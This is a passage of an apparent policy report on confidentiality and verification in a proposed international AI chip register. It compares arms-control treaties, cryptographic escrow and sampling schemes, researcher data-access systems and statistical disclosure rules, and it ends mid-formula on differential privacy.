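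Scher and colleagues defend the special treatment by arguing that the United States and China would insist on verifying compliance themselves. That is plausible, since neither is likely to rely on an international body's word for its security. But the draft also depends on other states joining, and they would give up more information than they received.

A party that spotted a discrepancy in the shared data might still be unable to inspect the site. A challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice, would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. If American officials noticed 3,000 chips missing in China, China could block the inspection, and the United States could do the same if the roles were reversed.

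Article XII of the draft would also let a member with credible evidence of a banned project sabotage, seize or destroy the chips as a last resort, including by military action. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips in declared sites would make them easier to disable. The register would help anyone planning such an attack because it would show each cluster's location and size.

### How existing treaties limit who can read the data

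The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) allowed either side to publish the data on both arsenals as of 1 September 1990 and the attached photographs, but not the coordinates or site diagrams, which they exchanged under a separate agreement. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, a US government commentary, the Soviet Union wanted this secrecy. The United States did not normally classify such information about its own facilities.

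Moscow was thus willing to give its main rival the exact locations of its nuclear sites, as long as the public could not see them. A government may likewise agree to let treaty parties see a compute register but oppose publishing it. The START I compromise also shows how the more secretive party can set the disclosure rule for both.

START I required more frequent updates than MIRI's 90-day schedule would. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, each side had to report a change within five days, giving the number and type of weapons, their location and the date. Each side also had to give a unique identifier for each missile on a mobile launcher. Because these missiles could move and looked much alike, inspectors could not tell from a count alone whether they were seeing the same one twice. AI chips are also movable and hard to tell apart, so serial numbers would help in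 the same way.

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia also exchanged detailed data on their weapons and published totals twice a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the exchanged data as a large database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons that the treaty limited. In September 2022 the published totals were 1,420 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,549 for Russia. The public could see from these totals that both countries were under the limit of 1,550, but not where their missiles were.

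Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped supplying the data. The two countries had extended the treaty to 5 February 2026, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, and it expired on that date. A compute treaty could break down in the same way, and its former members would still know everything they had already read. Chip counts would go out of date within a few years as owners replaced their hardware, but a data centre's address could stay accurate for decades.

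The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel in one respect, because private companies own most of the chemical plants it covers. Its Confidentiality Annex entitles each member state to the declarations it needs to be confident that the others are complying. A state can mark the information it supplies as confidential, and the organisation that runs the convention can publish only general information unless that state agrees to release more. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Where verification allows, they must store data in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

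The convention shows that treaty parties can get access to commercial data, but governments still have to make their companies take part. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law and the Commerce Department rules that required American firms to do so.

The IAEA shares less with its members. INFCIRC/153, its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, on which some member states sit, but only as far as its work requires. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Most governments therefore rely on the inspectors' conclusions and never see the underlying records. The secrecy duty MIRI proposes closely follows the wording of INFCIRC/153, but INFCIRC/153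 has no clause like the one in MIRI's proposal that gives two governments everything.

### When monitoring exposes too much

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse to be monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also reveal how to attack the state being monitored. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to prevent this. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the second would do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

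The amount of monitoring needed depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If future gains count as much as present ones, a simplified version of their condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt in that period. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most a cheater could lose. G is how much better off a state would be if it armed successfully than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

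As an invented example, suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The right side is then 4, and monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of detecting an attempt. If a state could arm faster, so that λ was 20%, the required chance would be 87.5%.

The upper limit depends on what else the monitoring reveals. Suppose that monitoring good enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would also expose so many weaknesses that the other state would prefer to attack. In the first example, a deal could work if monitoring detected between 33% and 60% of attempts, but in the second, no detection rate would work, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

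Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how this can go wrong. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

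Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no such danger. This is harder to establish than the claim that Saddam feared the inspections, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the US government. The evidence for his fear includes recordings of his meetings with senior officials.

Some deals have survived this problem because states could see enough without anyone's cooperation. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to agree on aircraft, partly because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

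Negotiators can also redesign monitoring to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

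Scher and colleagues expect data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of around 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. A rival would therefore learn little from a shared register about where the biggest sites are. It would learn more about small clusters, where intelligence is weakest and the register would help verification most.

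The chips themselves are more like the aircraft factories, because the same hardware can run a chatbot, train a banned model or analyse military images. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control is affected by how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. AI chips are difficult on both counts, because an inspector must look closely to see what the chips are doing, and doing so may expose unrelated military or commercial work.

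Private ownership could reduce the danger. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security, because those sites contain fewer state secrets. Some data centres would qualify, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US Defense Department. The owner field for their data centres would show only a commercial company, but the tenant field might reveal a military customer. Treaty members would probably want to leave such tenants out, which would also make it possible to hide a banned project.

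States may also be more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. That would make G larger in the model. If G were 100 in the first example, the required chance of detection would rise from 33% to 89%.

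Treaty parties have reason to share some fields more widely than others. Governments could match shipments using chip types, serial numbers, countries and dates, while only inspectors saw the addresses. A rival would then learn roughly how many chips each country had, but not which buildings to attack. Knowing those numbers could either calm an AI race or speed it up.

### Why a body that keeps secrets may learn more

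Some of the best evidence against a false declaration may come from spies or satellites. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) regards intelligence sharing as critical to effective arms control, despite the risks to the intelligence services and to the organisations they help. A government that shares a satellite image also reveals what its satellites can see. If it shares a report from a human source, the target may work out who supplied it.

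International organisations can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied every case of nuclear proliferation and the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA. They found that when the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA had also gained other powers, including wider access for inspectors under a 1997 model protocol, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to secrecy. The increase in sharing is more direct evidence for their theory.

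A draft chapter of Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* compares such organisations to bank vaults. A government gives sensitive details to a small group of approved staff, who check them and release only their conclusions. This works if governments trust the staff to protect the evidence and judge it fairly.

MIRI's draft would undermine that trust. Suppose Japanese intelligence discovered an undeclared cluster in China. If Japan told the technical body, that body would have to inform China, which could move the chips and look for the source. Japan would do better to tell only the United States, or to say nothing. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but Article X does not explain how to reconcile that promise with the duty to withhold nothing from the two governments. Drafters could fix both problems by letting the technical body withhold intelligence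 and whistleblowers' reports from the state they concern.

Company data creates a similar difficulty. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which the European Union accused South Korea of subsidising its shipbuilders. South Korea refused to share their cost data, arguing that competitors would benefit, so the EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a violation. A country that refused to name Brack's tenants would look equally suspicious, whatever its reason. It would have less excuse to refuse if it trusted an international body to keep the names secret.

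Treaty parties often cannot resolve a dispute using data with the sensitive details removed. Carnegie and Carson argue that totals rarely settle a trade dispute because the answer may lie in one company's accounts or contracts. Tracing missing chips presents the same problem. If B declared only that it had 500,000 H100-equivalents, the other parties could not tell whether the 3,000 chips from A were among them.

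The IAEA findings apply less well to companies. The findings concern governments that chose to share secrets about other states, whereas a chip owner would be legally required to report its own holdings. Confidentiality would therefore matter mainly for details that only the company knows, as it does in a national register.

Even a well-run vault for shared ownership data may not keep out rival states. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that the organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The official still thought the protection worthwhile because it kept out everyone else. That would be less reassuring for a compute register, because rival states are the most likely to steal its data.

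Secrecy also gives power to the states with the best intelligence, because they choose which violations to report. In a compute treaty, these states would probably include the United States and China, which would also be the two governments that see every register under MIRI's draft. Smaller members would struggle to tell whether these states were reporting their allies' violations as readily as their rivals'. If the technical body gave every member the results of shipment matching, including the size of each gap and the countries involved, smaller states could at least raise discrepancies that the larger ones had ignored.

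## Can a state prove its declaration is honest without showing all of it?

A state can prove much about a declaration while keeping most of it secret. With standard cryptography, it can fix the contents on the first day and later reveal individual entries to inspectors, who can check whether the state has changed them. After enough random inspections, other governments can be confident that nearly all the entries are true. But cryptography cannot show that the state has listed all its chips.

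### Fingerprints and trees

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a US standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string, so it works as a fingerprint of the text. If Country B publishes the fingerprint of its declaration today and shows the declaration next year, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because B cannot swap in a different declaration later.

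Short entries need an extra precaution because they can be guessed. Suppose B published the fingerprint of "Brack Cloud, 14 Canal Road, 20,000 H100s". A rival who knew everything but the chip count could compute the fingerprint for every count from 1 to 100,000 in less than a second and see which one matched. To prevent this, B adds a long random number to the entry before computing the fingerprint, and reveals that number only when it opens the entry.

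A Merkle tree lets B open one entry at a time, whereas a single fingerprint of the whole declaration would force it to open everything or nothing. Suppose there are four entries and Brack's is the last. B computes their fingerprints, F1 to F4. It joins F1 and F2 and takes the fingerprint of the result to get G1, then does the same with F3 and F4 to get G2. Finally, it joins G1 and G2 and takes the fingerprint of the result, which is called the root. B publishes only the root.

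To open Brack's entry, B shows the entry and its random number, plus F3 and G1. An inspector computes F4 from the entry, G2 from F3 and F4, and the root from G1 and G2. If the result matches the published root, Brack's entry was in the original declaration. The inspector learns nothing about what the other three entries contain. In a tree of a million entries, B would need to supply only 20 extra fingerprints to open one.

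### The escrow scheme

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a system for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the outset, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

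The size of an ordinary tree would reveal roughly how many sites there were. Philippe and colleagues therefore lay a grid over North Korea, with points about a mile apart, and give each of the 151,200 points its own place in the tree. They expect the country to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the entries would record that nothing is there, but outsiders couldn't tell these from the entries that record a site.

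Each site's entry has layers that the state can open at different times. Applied to Brack's 20,000 chips, the scheme would work like this:

1. Country B writes an inner layer with the chip type, count and serial numbers. It puts the names of the owner, beneficial owner and tenant in a separate layer.
2. It writes an outer layer with the site's coordinates, type and status, the fingerprints of the other layers, and two random numbers. One is B's own. The other comes from the inspectors and proves that B made the commitment after receiving it, so B cannot reuse an old one.
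3. B places the outer layer's fingerprint at the grid point for Canal Road, fills in every other point, and publishes the root.
4. When the parties agree on an inspection, B opens the outer layer, and shortly before the visit it opens the layer with the chip details. The names can stay closed.
5. Inspectors count the chips and compare serial numbers. If they find 17,000, B cannot pretend that it declared 17,000 all along.

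In the North Korean version, the state also agrees not to move weapons between sites. But owners of AI chips resell and move them, so B would have to publish a new root at every update, at least every 90 days under MIRI's draft treaty.

The scheme also depends on the hash function staying secure. Researchers broke an older function, SHA-1, by producing two different documents with the same fingerprint. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so a cheater would have to break all of them. Each side could choose one it trusts.

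### How many entries inspectors need to check

Opening Brack's entry tests only that entry. To judge the rest, inspectors have to pick at random. If a share f of the entries is false and they check n of them, the chance of catching at least one false entry is about

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If a fraction f of entries is false, the chance that n random checks all land on true entries is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks will find none of them about 5% of the time, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

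The size of the register hardly matters. 300 checks work about as well on ten million entries as on 100,000. The share of false entries matters a great deal, as this table shows for a register with one entry for each of a million chips:

| False entries | Share of register | Chance of catching one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | About 30 |
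| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling therefore catches large lies reliably but often misses small ones. This is one reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to AI projects that use thousands of chips. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognised only half, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of exposing a declaration in which 1% of entries were false.

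The state must not choose which entries to open, or it could leave the false ones until last. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest using public random numbers to choose. In their example, a state claims that 200 of its 300 missile silos are empty. It publishes a fingerprint for each empty silo, and every six months a random draw decides which one it must open for satellites to view. The number could come from the EuroMillions lottery, or from a University of Chile service that uses earthquake readings and data from Santiago's buses and trains. The draw takes place a day before the silo is opened, which Patton and Podvig think leaves too little time to remove a missile. Servers are easier to move, so chip inspectors would have to arrive sooner or already have cameras in place.

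Random checks also reveal some of what the escrow keeps secret. If B had a million chips, 300 random picks would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one of Brack's 20,000, and B would have to show inspectors where that chip was. A site with 100 chips would have a 3% chance of exposure. B might accept the risk to large sites, since foreign intelligence services can probably find sites as large as Brack's anyway.

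A dishonest state could also list the same chips twice. If smugglers had taken 3,000 of B's chips, B could replace those entries with the serial numbers of 3,000 chips it still had, and every entry would pass inspection. Patton and Podvig would open two entries at a time to look for repeats, but they acknowledge that the chance of finding one is small. Even if a state had listed 100 silos twice to reach 200, two random entries would match only 0.5% of the time. A tree with one place for each serial number, like the escrow's one place for each grid point, would rule out repeats.

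### Proving facts about entries that stay closed

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B's computer would run an agreed calculation on the secret entries and produce a short proof that it had run the calculation correctly. B could prove, for example, that the chips behind its published root add up to fewer than 500,000 H100-equivalents, or that none of the listed owners is on a sanctions list.

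No system like this is publicly known for chip ownership, but *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a prototype for warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records covering every move, repair and change of status. After each event, the owner sends the other country a fingerprint of the new record and a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the treaty's rules, such as limits on journey times. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so the owner cannot rewrite the history. The other country cannot tell from the fingerprints which records belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it can ask the owner to reveal particular fields, such as a location.

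A chip passport could work in a similar way. When Tarn Leasing sold its chips, Country A could prove that the buyer was on an approved list without naming the buyer.

The warhead prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof on a rented server and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. At that speed, separate proofs for Brack's 20,000 chips would take one server about 17 months, though a register could use one proof for a whole shipment. Much of the computation comes from using both an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither country has to trust the other's. Perry and Zhukov estimate that a function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would make the calculation more than 100 times smaller.

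A valid proof can still rest on false data. Perry and Zhukov expect the US and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because each country needs to know where its own weapons are. A government has less need for accurate records of privately owned chips, so a chip register would rely more on inspections.

Some checks need data from two governments. Finding the 3,000 chips that went missing between Countries A and B, for example, requires comparing A's export list with B's import list. With a cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation, the two governments can compare their lists without showing them to each other, and both learn only the result.

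Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives that rely on hardware. One is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data from both sides and releases only the answer. The other is a guarded computer that both sides have checked, which can take in a lot of information but let out very little. Baker and colleagues intend both methods mainly for secrets such as model weights, but say the methods could also protect ownership declarations. They consider the declarations less sensitive because a competitor cannot use a list of data centres as directly as a stolen model.

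The guarded computer looks like the better choice for ownership data. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related security features. A list of serial numbers is also small enough to compare on an ordinary computer in a locked room, without new AI chips.

Innocent mismatches would limit what any private comparison could achieve. They affected 75% of the reportable transfers of certain dual-use chemicals in 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0* (2025). The think tank is developing a shared ledger to reconcile the two sides' figures. If chip records were as inconsistent, A and B would have to reveal many of the entries.

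### Chips missing from the declaration

The methods described so far test whether every entry in a declaration is true, but they cannot show that the declaration is complete, since inspectors cannot sample a chip that is not on the list. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. If B had a million chips and truthfully listed 900,000, it could produce a valid proof that its total was below 950,000, because the proof would cover only the chips it had listed.

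The escrow's grid helps a little, because a state that leaves a point empty is declaring that it has no site there. If American officials suspected an undeclared site in North Korea, they could name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open that point. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could wait until its turn came. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection. But the officials would need a lead from a satellite or an informant, because checking 300 of the 151,200 points at random would give them a 0.2% chance of hitting a single hidden site.

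Inspectors would do much better with a list of B's chips compiled by someone other than B. If manufacturers and exporters recorded the serial number of every chip they sent to B, inspectors could pick 300 from those records and ask B to show them the chips. The sampling formula would then work for omissions too. If B had left 1% of the chips out of its declaration, inspectors would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Baker and colleagues propose a similar system that would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction.

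This is realistic for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. The factory's list could also have gaps, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes randomly inspecting plants for unregistered production and data centres for unregistered clusters.

Scher and Thiergart know of no such list for the millions of chips already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are learning to train one model on mixed hardware. Someone could add old, unregistered chips to a declared cluster and exceed a legal limit on training without the regulator noticing.

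Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state would choose the method least likely to fail. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching false entries but only a 20% chance of finding omitted chips, the state would omit chips. Raising the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 would then achieve little, and the money would be better spent on tracing old chips or rewarding whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even against a project spread over many small sites, since such a project would need more people to keep the secret.

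## Can outside researchers use the register without its contents leaking?

Outside researchers could study a compute register without taking a copy. Health services and statistical offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential records inside secure systems, where staff check the results before anyone publishes them. Preventing leaks through the results is harder, because a few firms own most AI chips and even a national total can reveal how many one of them has.

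### What researchers would do with the entries

Researchers could use the entries to check official figures. If Country B announces that it has 960,000 H100-equivalents, a researcher with the entries could find out whether officials counted rented chips twice, once under the owner and once under the tenant. The researcher could also look for sites with far too few chips for their power supply, which might expose the clerk's error that turned Brack Cloud's 20,000 chips into 2,000.

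Researchers could also measure how concentrated ownership is, treating companies with the same beneficial owner as one. Public estimates focus on the largest firms and would probably miss someone like Ruth Amsel, whose chips are spread across several smaller companies.

A third use is to study whether rules work. If a rule like the 2024 US proposal took effect with a threshold of 50,000 H100s, researchers could check whether companies were keeping their clusters just under it. If a dozen companies had clusters of 45,000 to 50,000 and almost none had slightly more, they would probably be doing so to avoid the rule. A national total would not show this pattern. Researchers could also compare tenants before and after the US remote-access rule of November 2026 to see whether restricted customers had left or had come back under new names.

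Most of these projects don't need company names, but replacing names with codes would do little to protect the biggest owners, because anyone who follows the industry could recognise an owner of 600,000 chips by its size. Whoever keeps the register would have to assume that researchers know whose entries they are using, and would have to control what leaves the system.

### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the data

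OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on the family-doctor records of England's National Health Service. Researchers apply to NHS England, which decides whether to approve each proposal, according to OpenSAFELY. They write their analysis code and test it on randomly generated dummy data. When the code works, they send it to a secure zone, where it runs on the real records. OpenSAFELY says researchers can look at the results inside the zone but need approval to take them out.

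At OpenSAFELY, two trained checkers independently review each release request. They can approve a file, ask for changes or reject it, and they reject any results for individual doctors' practices, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023). Researchers must also round all counts, which they often forget to do, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*.

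Checking outputs is quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, of which checkers answered 91% within seven days. In a sample of 75, about 55% took less than ten minutes to review and about 95% took less than half an hour. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects, leading to over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

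The platform also keeps a permanent public log of who ran code on the records, when they ran it, and who released the results. A chip register could do the same. An official or researcher who searched for Brack's entry without a good reason would then leave a trace that Brack could find.

In December 2025 the platform's staff fixed a weakness in another kind of log, the messages that help researchers find errors in their code. These messages were not designed to display patient data, but in rare cases they could show approved users rows of it, with codes in place of names. The fix shortened what appears on screen, and OpenSAFELY says no record-level data could have left the environment.

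Most of this design would suit a chip register. The register's makers could publish a version filled with invented data, and researchers could write their code on that. The rule against results for single practices would be harder to copy. Vaccine researchers rarely need to name a practice, but there are so few large chip owners that a ban on results about single owners would rule out much of what researchers would want to study.

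### The US research data centres

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let researchers work with individual records, but only in a secure setting. America's DataHub (2023) counted 33 centres, which the Census Bureau runs with other agencies. They hold confidential data from surveys, censuses and administrative sources. Some of these records cover businesses, which makes the centres more similar to a chip register than a health database is. According to the Census Bureau, some datasets are now available remotely, and agencies charge varying fees.

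Agencies review results before researchers can share them, as the American Economic Association explains. Anyone who discloses confidential Census Bureau records faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Census Bureau also lists the titles, abstracts and researchers of more than 600 projects that have used its data, so outsiders can see what kinds of study it allows.

Researchers apply through a portal that serves 16 US statistical agencies, whether or not they will use one of the centres. The portal received 317 applications in 2025, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the federal statistics centre that manages it. Reviews averaged 53 days when one agency was responsible and 129 days when several were. Since the portal opened in December 2022, applications that also needed approval from outside the system, such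 as a state government's, have averaged 196 days. An international register that asked every country in a study for permission would probably be even slower.

The US system also shows how easily research access can stop. Four of the 16 agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets in 2025, mostly for lack of staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six datasets in July and cancelled most projects using the suspended ones. NCSES does not suggest that anyone wanted to block particular findings. But a government that wanted to could block them by understaffing the review office, without refusing any applications.

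### The test-ban organisation's data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its data more closely resembles a register with treaty-party access, because governments share it with one another and must keep it confidential. Researchers can still use it through the organisation's virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC).

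Applicants to the CTBTO describe their project and say which data they need. CTBTO's *vDec* requires the project to be scientifically viable and the researchers and their organisation to sign a confidentiality contract. Each contract can authorise at most three people to request data, and they must state their nationality. Researchers receive only the data their study needs, free of charge. They may publish their findings but may not publish the raw data or pass it on. The CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response.

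This gives researchers more freedom than OpenSAFELY does, because they receive the data itself. The organisation relies on the contract to stop them from sharing it. That is reasonable for recordings of earthquakes and ocean noise, but a copied chip register could reveal customers and addresses to a rival, and enforcing the contract afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

Researchers can get only archived data from vDEC, so they cannot use it to follow events as they happen. States can choose to be more open with data from their own stations. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) explains that the state hosting a station owns its data, and that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have published data from their underwater-sound stations since 2014. Anyone can use a few lines of code to find the signal of North Korea's 2017 nuclear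 test in the recordings from Wake Island, a US territory in the Pacific.

Members of a compute treaty could make a similar arrangement. Entries would be confidential by default, but approved researchers could study old ones, and each government could publish its own. Old entries would be less useful to competitors, although the street addresses would remain useful. The treaty organisation might also benefit. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* reports that having many scientists evaluate the monitoring data improves its quality.

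### The EU's right of access to platform data

The three systems above hold data that public bodies have already collected. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data held by private companies that run online platforms or search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Companies used to offer some access voluntarily, but X withdrew its free data feed for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

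Applicants ask a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it, study risks to the EU as a whole (such as threats to elections), and publish their results free of charge.

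If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides can try mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work in a secure environment. A company that thinks the researchers have no right to any data may also be able to use Irish appeal routes, according to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

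The application system opened in October 2025, and its first year was slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At that point no researcher had obtained access, a Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes on the talk (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

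In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in detail how their own application for data was refused. On the day the portal opened, their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer requested TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were vetted researchers, partly because their documents were in a language it did not accept. It also found problems with their independence, their security, their reasons for wanting the data, and their plans for publishing results while protecting personal data.

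Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but concluded that it was a legal procedure and that a university needs to involve its lawyers and security staff from the start. They still support strict safeguards. Their experience suggests that a chip register with similar criteria would favour large, rich universities, at least until standard documents existed.

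Article 40 also covers data that is already public on a platform, but researchers apply to the company itself for this data. X rejected about three-quarters of such applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns's notes on another talk. Differences between the applications may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, and cites the decision as an example of how it enforces access to public data. In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision and called it a "secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

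A compute register would avoid some of these delays because the body keeping it would already have the data and know what each field meant. Researchers would not have to guess what data a company stored or wait for the company to provide it. The US agencies' average of 53 days is probably a better guide to the waiting time than the EU's first year.

### How a total can give away one owner

Suppose the largest owner in Country B has 600,000 H100-equivalents, the second-largest has 300,000, and six small owners have 10,000 each. The government publishes only the total, 960,000. The second-largest owner subtracts its own 300,000 and learns that the other owners have 660,000 combined. If it assumes that the largest owner has all of them, its estimate is only 10% too high.

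Statistical offices have a test for this, the p% rule. A total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p%. That happens when

T − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> < (p/100) × x<sub>1</sub>

where T is the total, x<sub>1</sub> is the largest contribution and x<sub>2</sub> is the second largest. The left side is what the small owners have, here 60,000. With p at 10, the right side is also 60,000, so the total just passes. With p at 15, the right side is 90,000 and the total fails. Offices often keep their value of p secret, because knowing it would help a firm narrow its guess.

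The rule assumes that the second firm knows nothing about the small owners, which is optimistic for AI chips. If the firm knew from market research that the small owners had between 50,000 and 70,000 chips in total, it could estimate the largest owner's holdings at between 590,000 and 610,000, within 2% of the true figure.

An office can protect an unsafe total by withholding it or by combining it with another. Suppose Country B's neighbour has three owners with 250,000, 200,000 and 150,000. The combined total for both countries is 1,560,000, and if the second firm subtracts its own 300,000, its estimate of the largest owner's holdings is 110% too high. But if the neighbour also publishes its own total of 600,000, anyone can subtract that from the combined total to get B's 960,000. Two results that are safe separately can reveal an owner's holdings when combined, so checkers need to compare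 each new result with everything already published.

Measures of concentration leak even more. The most common, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For Country B it is about 4,889. If the government has also published the total number of chips, the second-largest owner can work out that its own share is 31.25%, which contributes 977 to the index. It can subtract this and take the square root of the rest to estimate the largest owner's share at 62.55%, or about 600,500 chips. That is within 0.1% of the actual holding, because squaring makes the small owners' shares add very little to the index.

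A checker could let a researcher publish only a range. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the researcher might report that Country B is above that level. This would be enough for many policy questions, but it wouldn't show whether concentration had risen from 4,500 to 4,900.

### Why random noise works badly here

Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics. Unlike the p% rule, it guarantees a mathematical limit on what even an attacker with a lot of outside knowledge can learn. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, after its staff had reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census and correctly identified about 17% of the population.

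Take two registers that are the same except for one owner's chips. A method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

P(result from the first register) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result from the second register)

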